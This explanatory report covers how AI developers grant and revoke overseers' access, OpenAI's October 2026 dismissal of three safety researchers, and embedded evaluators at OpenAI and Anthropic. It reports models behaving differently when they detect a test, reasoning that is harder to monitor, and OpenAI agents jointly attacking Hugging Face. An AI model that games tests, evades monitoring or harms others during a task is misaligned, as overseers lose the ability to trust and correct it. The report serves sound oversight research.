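# Revoking oversight access to AI systems when an overseer's status changes

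## What oversight access is and what revoking it can undo

Oversight access is what a developer of artificial intelligence (AI) gives an overseer, a person or body that checks how an AI system behaves, how safe it is, or how its developer conducts itself. The access can cover accounts, premises, documents, unreleased versions of a model and conversations with staff. The developer grants it because of who the overseer is at the time, and that can change when an employee loses the job, a rival company buys the evaluation firm, or an election replaces the government behind a testing institute. The developer may then want to revoke the access. It can easily disable a login, but it cannot take back what the overseer has learned.

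### Who oversees AI systems

Most of the checking happens inside the companies that build the models. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, reports that internal teams at its member firms first assess what a new model can do and then its safeguards. Third parties may complement both assessments.

These third parties are often small specialist organisations. METR, a nonprofit, measures, among other things, how long a task AI agents can complete on their own. Apollo Research tests models for deception, and SecureBio tests them for biological risks. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) divides such work into tests that evaluators run using their own methods, reviews of the developer's methods, and sessions in which subject experts test a model on scenarios from their field.

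Governments also run institutes, including the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Nine countries and the European Union belong to an international network for this work. NAAIMES (2026) dates the network to November 2024.

Outside evaluators mostly have access because a developer chose to grant it, so the developer can usually choose to withdraw it. About 40 specialists met in May 2026 at RUSI, a British security think tank, to discuss what access evaluators need. RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance* describes current arrangements as fragmented and largely dependent on private companies, with no shared definition of access.

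### Why an overseer needs more than a user has

An ordinary chatbot user has black-box access, which means they can only send inputs and read outputs. White-box access also lets someone inspect the model's weights (the numbers set during training), activations (the numbers computed while the model runs) and architecture. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) adds "outside-the-box" access, meaning access to information about how the developer trained and deployed the system, such as code, documentation and internal test findings.

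Black-box testing has become a less reliable guide to how a system would behave in practice, because newer models can often tell a test from real use and behave differently when they do. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats such testing as the minimum that any auditor should have, partly on the assumption that repeated queries show a system's practical behavior faithfully. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) gives figures from a joint project with OpenAI in which researchers edited the written reasoning of the model o3, which ordinary users cannot do. The rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed passages about being in a test, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such passages.

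Reading a model's reasoning is not enough either. When Anthropic examined the internals of its model Mythos Preview, it found signs of unstated awareness of being tested in 6.5% of cases, while the model stated this awareness in 0.8%. Apollo Research has an interest in the conclusion because it asks developers for deeper access, but the Mythos Preview figures come from Anthropic.

The value of access also depends on when an evaluator gets it. The public version of a model has safety filters and usage limits that hide what it could do without them. An evaluator who waits for release also finds a danger only once the public is exposed to it. Even a test shortly before release may come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a model can do serious harm while the developer is using it only internally, and that a test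 just before release could not have caught the causes of the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face.

Some of the evidence concerns the company more than the model, and the company has reasons not to publish it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, so Anthropic shows it to evaluators, who publish their conclusions. This works only if evaluators learn information that the public does not, and a developer will worry about that information if an evaluator's position changes.

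### How much developers normally share

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between model access, information about the model, and time. It also places "grey-box" access between black-box and white-box access. Grey-box access gives a partial view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. The paper uses these distinctions to define three access levels, each of which includes the one above it in the table.

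| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Queries before release, also to versions without safety training; raw reasoning; safety filters on or off | System prompt, sensitive topics in the training data, design and performance of safety filters | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 (grey-box) | Further training on the evaluator's own data; output probabilities; responses of the filters | Tool settings, description of the developer's own test methods | At least 20 business days |
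| AL3 (white-box) | Activations and gradients (the signals that adjust weights in training); direct tests of the filters | Breakdown of training data, full internal reports and transcripts, filter thresholds, collections of hostile prompts | More than 20 business days |

In January 2026, outside evaluators in practice had the access described near the top of this table, or less than any level it lists. Charnock and colleagues report that 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but that external evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. They knew of no white-box evaluation of a closed commercial model by outsiders, though they worked from public documents, and private arrangements may have gone further. They also note that the code leaves room for disagreement about what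 each level requires.

In October, six METR employees received access to Anthropic's internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessors. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that model architecture and customer data, among other things, stayed off limits. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that one of them, Goodfire, is to analyse models during training runs. Arrangements like these let a few overseers leave with far more information than a week of queries did.

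### Three kinds of thing an overseer receives

Developers guard model internals most closely. The file of weights, for example, would let its holder run the model without the developer. Lesser forms of access can also expose internals. Charnock and colleagues cite research that worked out a model's size and parts of its architecture from output probabilities alone. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, cost aside, stronger access brings an auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system from scratch.

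Evaluation results are records of what a model did under test, such as scores, transcripts and reports. The o3 figures above are an example.

Someone with predictive knowledge can forecast what an AI agent will do in a given situation. For example, a person who has studied the o3 experiment can expect that model to take more covert actions when nothing in its surroundings suggests a test. They don't need any files to make this forecast. People can gain predictive knowledge through black-box access alone, without ever seeing the model's weights, so a developer can't keep its agent's habits private just by withholding the internals.

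### Three layers of revocation

Revoking access can mean closing the channel, recovering retained copies, or cancelling retained knowledge. Each layer needs the cooperation of different people.

The channel is the live means of access, such as an account, a laptop or a building pass. The developer controls it and can close it within minutes, without asking the overseer. Charnock and colleagues recommend temporary accounts that disable themselves, a practice they take from other industries. Even after the developer closes the channel, a former overseer can usually still use a model that is on public sale as a customer, which gives them black-box access to the released version.

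Retained copies are the files, transcripts, reports or weights that an overseer still has after the channel closes. The developer depends on the overseer to return or delete them, or on a court to compel the overseer to do so, and can rarely prove that no duplicate exists. Preventing copying is more dependable, for example by having evaluators run their analyses through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Apollo Research's *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* suggests privacy-preserving technology or a secure room for the same purpose.

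Retained knowledge is what the overseer remembers or can infer without any file. Contracts can restrict its use, but they do not remove it. In excerpts OpenAI published in 2025 from its agreements with evaluators, confidential information includes "knowledge" about the company and its products, and the evaluator may use it only for the work for OpenAI. Under another excerpt, this duty ends two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets. To enforce these terms, OpenAI would have to notice that a former evaluator had acted on a memory, which is much harder than noticing a stolen file.

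The same excerpts also treat the evaluator's own work product as confidential. Recovering copies may therefore mean taking back an overseer's findings along with the developer's secrets, and a later overseer could lose part of the record to build on. The published excerpts contain no clause on returning or destroying material, though the full contracts may.

| What the overseer received | Closing the channel | Recovering retained copies | Cancelling retained knowledge |
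|---|---|---|---|
| Model internals | Yes, by the developer | Unnecessary if the weights never left the developer's servers; otherwise only the holder can delete them | No; a court can penalise the use of remembered trade secrets |
| Evaluation results | Yes, by the developer, for files on its own systems | Partly, by the holder; nobody can recall a published report | No; a main finding often fits into one sentence |
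| Predictive knowledge | The developer can end new observation of unreleased models; existing forecasts remain | Partly, by the holder, for notes and transcripts | No; the developer can only change the agent until the forecasts fail |

A developer can act on knowledge without the holder's help only in the lower right-hand cell. How quickly forecasts about an agent lose their value, with or without deliberate changes, is an empirical question.

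### Why one fact serves an overseer and an adversary

To judge whether a safety filter is too lax, an evaluator needs to know the threshold at which it blocks a request. An attacker would want the same number in order to stay just below it.

What evaluators need to see overlaps widely with what could do harm if leaked, because evaluators look for weaknesses. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) says developers want to keep details of safety measures private, since a leak could help people bypass them. It also says evaluators need a version of the model without safeguards. Government institutes face the same problem with their own findings. According to UK AISI, its Canadian counterpart argues for maximum transparency about evaluations but would still withhold sensitive test data and insights into how to defeat safeguards.

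Bucknall and colleagues describe the conflict using three sets of facts: those the developer wants to keep from the evaluator (*P*), those the evaluator requires (*R*), and those the evaluator knows (*I*). A privacy problem exists if *P* and *R* overlap. At the start, the evaluator knows none of the facts in *P*. Granting access adds some of the facts that are in both *P* and *R* to *I*.

After a status change, a former overseer has no evaluation left to run, so *R* becomes empty, while *I* stays as large as it was on the last day of work. The developer can stop *I* from growing by closing the channel, but has no way to make it smaller. If the former overseer now works for a competitor or a hostile government, facts that the developer disclosed as part of a safeguard are now a risk to the developer, even though nobody has leaked anything and a search for new disclosures would find none.

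Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators who serve several AI companies could inadvertently carry tacit knowledge from one to another.

### Revocation, expiry and refusal

Access can also end, or fail to begin, without anyone revoking it. Revocation is a decision to withdraw access that the overseer would otherwise still have. Access expires when it reaches a date or condition that both sides accepted at the outset. For example, Apollo Research announced in November 2026 that it would place six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026). If they leave when the four months are over, their access will have expired, not been revoked.

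Refusal concerns access the overseer never had. In early December 2026, Apollo Research's head of research publicly complained that OpenAI was not providing the access it had promised, and OpenAI's head of research replied that the complaint misrepresented the offer. Neither side has publicly named a request that OpenAI turned down. From what is publicly known, the dispute is about the scope of new access.

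When a developer refuses access, the evaluator gets no copies and learns nothing, but the check never takes place. When access expires or is revoked, the overseer keeps whatever it learned. An evaluator who knows the end date can finish the tests and write up the findings, whereas revocation may interrupt both. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) recommends that agreements define in advance when a developer may expand, restrict or revoke access. An evaluator can then at least foresee that access might be revoked, even without knowing the date.

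### Two errors to weigh

When an overseer's status changes, a developer can mistakenly leave access with a party that has become hostile. Live access to a model without safeguards is the most serious case because, as Charnock and colleagues point out, a malicious evaluator could use such a model to help with a cyberattack. The specialists at the RUSI meeting rated the risks of stolen credentials, leaked commercial information and malicious misuse as low, medium or high, depending on the level of access.

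The opposite error is to remove a check that was still needed. The harm grows quickly because findings about AI systems soon become outdated. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion that was accurate at the time of an audit may mislead within days or weeks. An old report therefore cannot replace an overseer who is no longer there. Few people are qualified to take over, and a replacement needs time to design tests and learn the developer's systems.

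The power to revoke access can weaken oversight even when nobody uses it. Brundage and colleagues observe that an auditor whose fee does not depend on the results may still believe that keeping access depends on favourable findings. A change in the overseer's status can serve as a pretext for removing an unwelcome critic, and outsiders may struggle to tell the pretext from a real security concern.

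Which error is worse depends on how much the live channel adds to what the party already holds. It adds a great deal for an evaluator with an open account on an unreleased model without safeguards, so closing it at once guards against a serious risk and loses little. A former overseer may instead be valuable to an adversary because they remember how a model already on sale tends to behave. Closing that person's channel ends their oversight but does little to reduce the danger.

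A developer can usually narrow an overseer's access, instead of revoking it entirely, while finding out whether the status change matters. It could use role-based permissions, monitoring, or controlled testing environments, which are among the mitigations discussed at RUSI. Brundage and colleagues propose rapid independent mediation for disputes over access, and they would have auditors draw adverse conclusions about a company that refuses access without adequate justification.

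## Dismissed safety staff: OpenAI in October 2026

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who worked on the safety of its models. OpenAI says they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three deny leaking anything and call the reasons they heard a pretext. Both sides have published statements, but OpenAI has not publicly identified the information it believes they mishandled.

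### Their work before the dismissals

Much of the three researchers' work concerned the chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces while working out an answer. Staff can read it to find out why an agent acted as it did, as long as the model keeps writing its reasoning down. In 2025, before joining OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni led a paper arguing that developers should preserve this ability. Wang was a co-author, as were leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

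*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the letter Korbak, Wang and Balesni published after their dismissal, describes what each of them did at the company. Korbak studied why the reasoning of OpenAI's newest models, the Astra class, had become harder to monitor. Balesni, a founding member of Apollo Research, worked on tests of whether models follow their developers' intentions. Wang, who had previously led a team at UK AISI, co-led OpenAI's programme of safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

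Korbak and Balesni also worked on the inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents had acted together. OpenAI let two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, examine internal records of the attack, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal investigation, describes disagreement inside OpenAI over how much METR should see. Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property, while Korbak warned that METR would not get enough access. OpenAI settled on a limited inquiry.

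METR contracted Ryan Greenblatt, who was Redwood's chief scientist that summer, to help read the logs. Korbak communicated with him on OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

Balesni knew Greenblatt through a different project. Greenblatt had drafted a proposal that AI companies avoid building models that reason for longer while writing less of it down. Balesni posted a link to it in a Slack channel whose two dozen members included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal, and he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He says that OpenAI authorised him to speak with Greenblatt about it, and that he then gave Greenblatt a version without company secrets.

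### The leak investigation

The technology news site *The Information* reported on 1 September that a new technique made Astra more powerful but made its thinking less visible. Pachocki publicly called the reporting "confused". Within weeks OpenAI began looking for the source, and its security team called in Balesni, Korbak and Wang, among others.

The security officers asked the three to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the officers named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' Signal chats with him. Some of the researchers had set those messages to disappear. Greenblatt denies giving *The Information* any confidential material.

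A week later OpenAI summoned the three again, to simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m., and fired them. In a post reproduced by The Indian Express (2026), Korbak wrote that a security guard took his badge and walked him out of the building. The exact day is uncertain. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the firings to 1 October, but Forlini's (2026) *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* gives that as the date of the first press report.

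The three published their letter on 8 October, addressed to the Safety and Security Committee and two other bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. They asked the company to avoid developments that make models still harder to monitor, to keep its September promise to embed outside assessors, and to set clear rules on how staff may work with outside safety organisations. A research leader at OpenAI replied in a staff memo that the company "strongly" agreed with these recommendations, so the open dispute is about why the three lost their jobs.

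### Two accounts of the reasons

OpenAI's research leaders said on 9 October that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". They described a significant breach of trust that went beyond what the three had covered in their letter. OpenAI also told the broadcaster NPR that the three had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*.

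OpenAI denies that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out. Its research leaders wrote that critical debates about safety happen at the company every day, that they forgive good-faith mistakes, and that OpenAI does not dismiss employees for raising concerns. They gave no further details, saying they generally keep individual employment matters private.

The three dismissed employees each say they heard a different reason. Korbak says OpenAI told him, orally and without details, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He responds that talking to METR was his job. In the letter, he and his colleagues add that OpenAI was still writing its policies for such an inquiry while it was under way, and that he tried to follow them as they stood at the time.

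Balesni says OpenAI told him in his exit call that he had been speaking too much to third-party safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. He says he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He wrote in a post quoted by Associated Press (2026) that he believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

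Wang says she was told she was dismissed for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, and she asked the company to remove it nearly a year before her dismissal, but the IT department never did. She says the executive's messages appeared mixed in with her own, and that in September she opened a sensitive one by mistake and reported it to the executive within minutes.

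OpenAI has responded to only some of this. A spokeswoman said the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the sole reason for the firings. She also said OpenAI had no problem with Wang's access itself, but did not explain what it objected to. Forlini notes that OpenAI did not link the dismissals to communication with METR in its comments to *Fortune*. OpenAI's statement to NPR, however, implies that the work with outside evaluators was at least part of the reason.

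The three deny being the source for *The Information* and argue that they had no motive, because the article damaged their attempt to get companies to agree on limits. This is reasonable, but the information could still have leaked indirectly through someone they trusted. OpenAI has published no evidence that any of them passed on a secret. The timing fits both accounts. The three had been pressing the company on METR's access and on monitoring, which could have made them unwelcome. The same work also brought Korbak and Balesni into constant contact with outsiders, which gave them more opportunities than most employees to break a rule about information.

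Several facts that would help decide between the accounts are still missing from the public record:

- what information OpenAI believes the three mishandled, and whether any of it left the company;
- who spoke to *The Information*;
- whether a written policy covered Korbak's messages to Greenblatt when he sent them;
- what role, if any, a memo to the board played. The three mention rumours about one and say that OpenAI never raised it with them.

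The disappearing messages make the second half of the first question harder to answer, because a deleted chat cannot show whether the person who wrote it leaked anything. The blogger thezvi, who is openly sceptical of OpenAI, accepts that the company's first statement was compatible with anything from a pretext to a violation so serious that OpenAI had to act.

### What ended with the job

The guard took Korbak's badge during the meeting, ending Korbak's access to the building. Neither side has said when the three lost their accounts, though employers usually disable accounts when they collect badges. OpenAI held the meetings at the same time, so none of the three could learn of a colleague's dismissal and copy files before their own.

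If Wang is right, OpenAI left inbox access in place for most of a year after the person who held it asked to have it removed, although revoking it would have taken minutes. Delegated access is easy to overlook because it runs through another person's account. To revoke all of someone's access on their last day, a company needs a list of what it has granted.

OpenAI inspected the phones for retained copies and evidence of sharing. It did this while the three were still employees and had a strong reason to cooperate. Disappearing messages had already reduced what the inspections could find. Korbak defends the disappearing-message setting as a basic security practice in Silicon Valley, and it does protect confidential conversations if someone later steals a phone. OpenAI has not announced whether it asked the three to return or delete any files.

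None of these steps affected what the three remember. Korbak remembers what he learned about the reasoning of Astra-class models. Balesni knows how OpenAI tests for misbehaviour and presumably where the tests are weak. Wang knows how the company argues internally that a model is safe. They also know much about who wanted what during the arguments over METR. A competitor could use some of this knowledge, as could an outside assessor deciding which records to request.

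The three have used what they know to keep scrutinising the company in public. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes Balesni's response to OpenAI's November agreements with four outside assessors. Without needing any files, Balesni reported that in his last week at OpenAI he had watched external auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. He had asked colleagues why this was necessary when the chief executive, Sam Altman, had already promised assessors employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer.

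METR was one of the four assessors, so OpenAI did not use the dismissals to end its work with METR, as the three had feared it would. All three regard the new terms as a retreat from Altman's promise. The agreements do not replace what Korbak and Balesni contributed to oversight inside the company. Korbak had handled the technical side of the METR inquiry and could tell an evaluator where to look, and Balesni was promoting a cross-company agreement on monitoring to OpenAI's leadership.

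### Contracts, trade secrets and new jobs

Companies usually rely on confidentiality agreements to restrict what former employees do with the copies and knowledge they keep. Employees promise to return company files and not to disclose or exploit confidential information, normally even after they leave.

A non-disparagement agreement goes further, because it forbids even criticism that reveals nothing confidential. In 2024 OpenAI employees complained that the company had asked staff to sign such agreements and had tied the agreements to employees' shares, so speaking out could cost them a great deal of money. The South China Morning Post reports that OpenAI then said it would release past employees from the agreements. Such an agreement could have covered much of the October letter, which criticises OpenAI without disclosing any model design. Jacob Hilton, a former employee, credited the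 company for the change but warned that staff might still fear being fired and sued for damages.

Trade-secret law applies even without a contract. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 defines a trade secret as information that has economic value because others do not know it, and that its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret. An unpublished model architecture would normally qualify, but a researcher's general sense of how reasoning models behave under test is closer to professional experience, which people may take with them. A court can forbid someone to use or disclose a secret, order steps to protect it and award damages, whether the person copied the secret or remembers it. But the company has to show misappropriation or a real threat of it, which is hard if the person only remembers the secret.

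A non-compete clause avoids this difficulty. The employee promises not to work for a competitor for some time after leaving, so the employer only has to prove where the person now works. But California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, voids such clauses under section 16600 of its Business and Professions Code, with narrow exceptions such as the sale of a business. Since 2024, California law has also barred employers from trying to enforce a void clause even if the employee signed it in another state.

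Courts in some other states can achieve a similar result without a clause if they accept that a person in a near-identical job would inevitably use the old employer's secrets. A California appeal court rejected that theory in *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* in 2002. Under the federal act, a judge may base conditions on someone's new job only on evidence of threatened misappropriation, and "not merely on the information the person knows".

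A court applied these rules in a suit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer who had accepted a job at OpenAI, alleging that he had copied confidential files before leaving. In early September Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, issued a temporary restraining order. She required Li to surrender his personal devices and give access to his online storage accounts, and barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI or another competitor.

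The order was an emergency measure and did not decide whether Li had stolen anything. It could help xAI find and remove copies, but Lin could not order Li to forget what he had learned. Under the federal act, she also could not have kept him out of a new job solely because of what he knew. The restriction on his work depended on the allegation that he had taken files.

Li was an engineer, not an overseer, but the same law would apply to a former safety team member. OpenAI has not mentioned a lawsuit in its public statements about Korbak, Balesni and Wang. To have a court restrict where they work next, OpenAI would need evidence of copying or threatened disclosure. Their expertise in monitoring would not be enough.

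### Disclosures a company may not punish

Legislators have made exceptions to these tools so that companies cannot use secrecy to hide wrongdoing. The Defend Trade Secrets Act gives immunity to anyone who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Former employees have this immunity too, whatever their confidentiality agreement says.

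California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, adds protection for employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents at developers of the most advanced AI models. A developer may not use a contract or policy to prevent these employees from making a protected disclosure, or retaliate against them for making one. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. The act sets the threshold for a catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

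An employee can make the disclosure to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel. The list does not include independent evaluators or journalists, so Korbak's conversations with METR would not count as protected disclosures under SB 53 merely because METR was investigating a serious incident. Balesni's discussions with senior people inside OpenAI are closer to qualifying, but he would still have to show that they concerned the kind of danger the act describes.

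Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, said on the basis of the first press report that OpenAI appeared to be "firing whistleblowers", according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* that twenty House Democrats asked Altman at the end of October to protect OpenAI's whistleblowers. In ordinary speech, anyone who warns about a danger is a whistleblower, but whether the three dismissed employees legally qualify depends on what they disclosed, to whom, and whether the disclosure contributed to their dismissal.

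A lawsuit under SB 53 could reveal facts missing from the public statements. If an employee showed that a protected disclosure contributed to their dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove to the court, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. This protection comes only after a dismissal, and an employee deciding whether to answer an evaluator's question may not want to depend on winning a case later.

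### The effect on the staff who remain

Korbak and his colleagues argue that the dismissals have frightened the people still at OpenAI. He told the *Wall Street Journal* that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties and raise safety concerns. Pamela Mishkin, another former employee, wrote in a post that thezvi quotes that embedded evaluators depend on safety researchers whom both the executives and the evaluators trust.

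This evidence comes from people who have left, several of them in conflict with the company. thezvi observes that current staff have not commented. Their silence could mean that they are afraid, or only that they do not want to discuss colleagues' dismissals in public. OpenAI replies that many of its researchers already work productively with outside safety organisations. The November agreements partly support this, since they provide for discussions between assessors and OpenAI's researchers.

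The claim is still plausible, and it does not depend on OpenAI's motive. An employee who knows that three colleagues lost their jobs over information handling, but not what they did wrong, will sensibly avoid anything that might resemble it, including informal conversations with evaluators, even if the real violation was something else. Earlier dismissals add to this caution. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reports that OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in 2024 over alleged leaks. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

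OpenAI may have good legal and ethical reasons for not publishing the details of a personnel case, but it could still reduce the uncertainty by giving staff the written rules that the three asked for. Anthropic's instructions to its staff about METR list the off-limits categories, and a researcher can check a list like that before a conversation. In November OpenAI described protocols for its own assessors that, according to thezvi, limit whom they can talk to. Researchers whom OpenAI has cleared for those discussions can answer questions, but anyone else whom an assessor contacts, as Greenblatt and Korbak contacted each other on Signal, would be taking a personal risk by replying.

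## Outside evaluators inside a laboratory: METR at Anthropic and the assessors at OpenAI

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer's premises and systems for a period while still employed by another organisation. Between July and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic made three such arrangements whose main terms are public.

METR and Redwood Research started with a pilot at OpenAI that tested how well the company monitors its own agents. In October, Anthropic let in a team from METR. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit research lab) and Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes. The terms below come from the organisations' announcements and Reuters reports.

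| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 21 July to 11 August | From October; no public end date | Agreements of 16 November; four months for Apollo Research, six weeks for Transluce |
| People | One from each organisation | Six | Six from Apollo Research; other numbers not public |
| Equipment | OpenAI devices that never left the premises | Anthropic computers and office space | Not public |
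| Access | Internal code, documentation and some technical staff | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, data and documents for an agreed task |
| Known exclusions | Not public | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | Internal Slack; employees OpenAI has not approved |
| Publication | A broad summary, which OpenAI could redact | No veto; redactions in narrow categories | Different for each assessor |

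METR and Redwood's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack that summer had separate terms, which the published report describes in unusual detail.

### What the evaluators may see

Anthropic bars employees from sharing certain categories of information with METR's team. They may share other information as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to Infobae, which quotes the company's announcement. OpenAI instead defines a task for each assessor and provides material for that task.

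Apollo Research is to assess four claims: that training gave OpenAI's models no incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, that demanding tests do not provoke subversion, that the models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind subversion. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo will receive relevant code, data and training results, and will be able to query unfinished models. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, but has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable.

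METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. METR sets its own priorities within that run. OpenAI and METR also have a preliminary agreement on a broader test of monitoring, but have not settled its scope. Transluce will check the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests, and the two intend to continue this work for about eight weeks in early 2027. thezvi, who reproduces much of OpenAI's and Apollo's announcements, points out that none of the assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

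OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR's assessment covers less than METR had proposed. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), METR said in October that outside investigators should ideally have about as much access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. The magazine, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, considers the agreements far too restrictive to count as independent assessment.

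The Hugging Face inquiry shows how a narrow scope can limit the evidence available to outside evaluators. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that OpenAI first planned a two-day visit to its premises, during which they worked with a selection of about 285 transcripts. They told OpenAI that the data were incomplete, and OpenAI invited them back twice. They received a broader set of 1,196 transcripts only on the last visit, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board at the centre of the incident. If OpenAI had let their access expire after two days, the report would have been based on the smaller selection.

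Even then, the investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or query the main model involved in the attack, which OpenAI said it had withdrawn from its own researchers too. They could request data and question researchers, and they spoke to nine of them in some depth.

Anthropic's approach gives METR a better chance of finding something that nobody thought to show it. But Anthropic will not know exactly what METR's team has learned, because an evaluator can pick up information in any conversation at work. OpenAI can keep a fairly complete record of what it gave each assessor. If an assessor later joined a competitor, that record would help OpenAI judge which plans or safeguards to change.

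### Whom they may question

Apollo Research may speak only with employees OpenAI has selected, although it can suggest names. If any other employee contacts Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Employees therefore cannot raise concerns privately through Apollo, and some may be especially cautious after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October.

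Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says interviews matter because employees can tell evaluators what they are missing. She objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. OpenAI responds that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It adds that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list.

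Apollo has also agreed not to publish information based on conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a team had skipped a planned test, Apollo could ask OpenAI to confirm this or look for evidence in the records it is allowed to see. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could publicly report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but it could not publish the engineer's remark without independent evidence.

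Such a rule is reasonable because employees can be mistaken or repeat a rumour, but it makes the date when access ends more important. While Apollo's team is inside OpenAI, it can look for evidence that would make a remark publishable. After the team leaves, it relies largely on OpenAI to attest to any remark it has not yet verified. Ending access early could therefore keep some findings out of the report even if OpenAI redacted nothing.

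METR has asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, according to Reuters. Escorts accompanied the METR and Redwood researchers on site at OpenAI in the summer. The published terms do not specify whether the escorts sat in on conversations. If they did, employees would have had to decide how frank to be in front of a representative of their employer.

### What they may publish

In the Hugging Face inquiry, OpenAI could redact any non-public information. The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 of them in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model.

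Readers can at least see where most of the redactions are, because the investigators and OpenAI agreed on wording to mark them. The report also opens with a statement that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions. In the monitoring exercise, by contrast, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose redactions. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report, published a broad summary, and said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

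OpenAI described a more open practice when Reuters asked about its terms in October. It said it normally redacts confidential information, and evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. The summer exercise was a pilot, so its terms may have been an exception.

The November agreements differ by assessor. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not request them simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions and the reader's ability to assess them. Transluce cannot publicly share results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire, which OpenAI reportedly considered buying, will publish some of what it learns, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. thezvi compares Goodfire's role to contract work.

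Anthropic ties publication rights to three tiers of evaluator:

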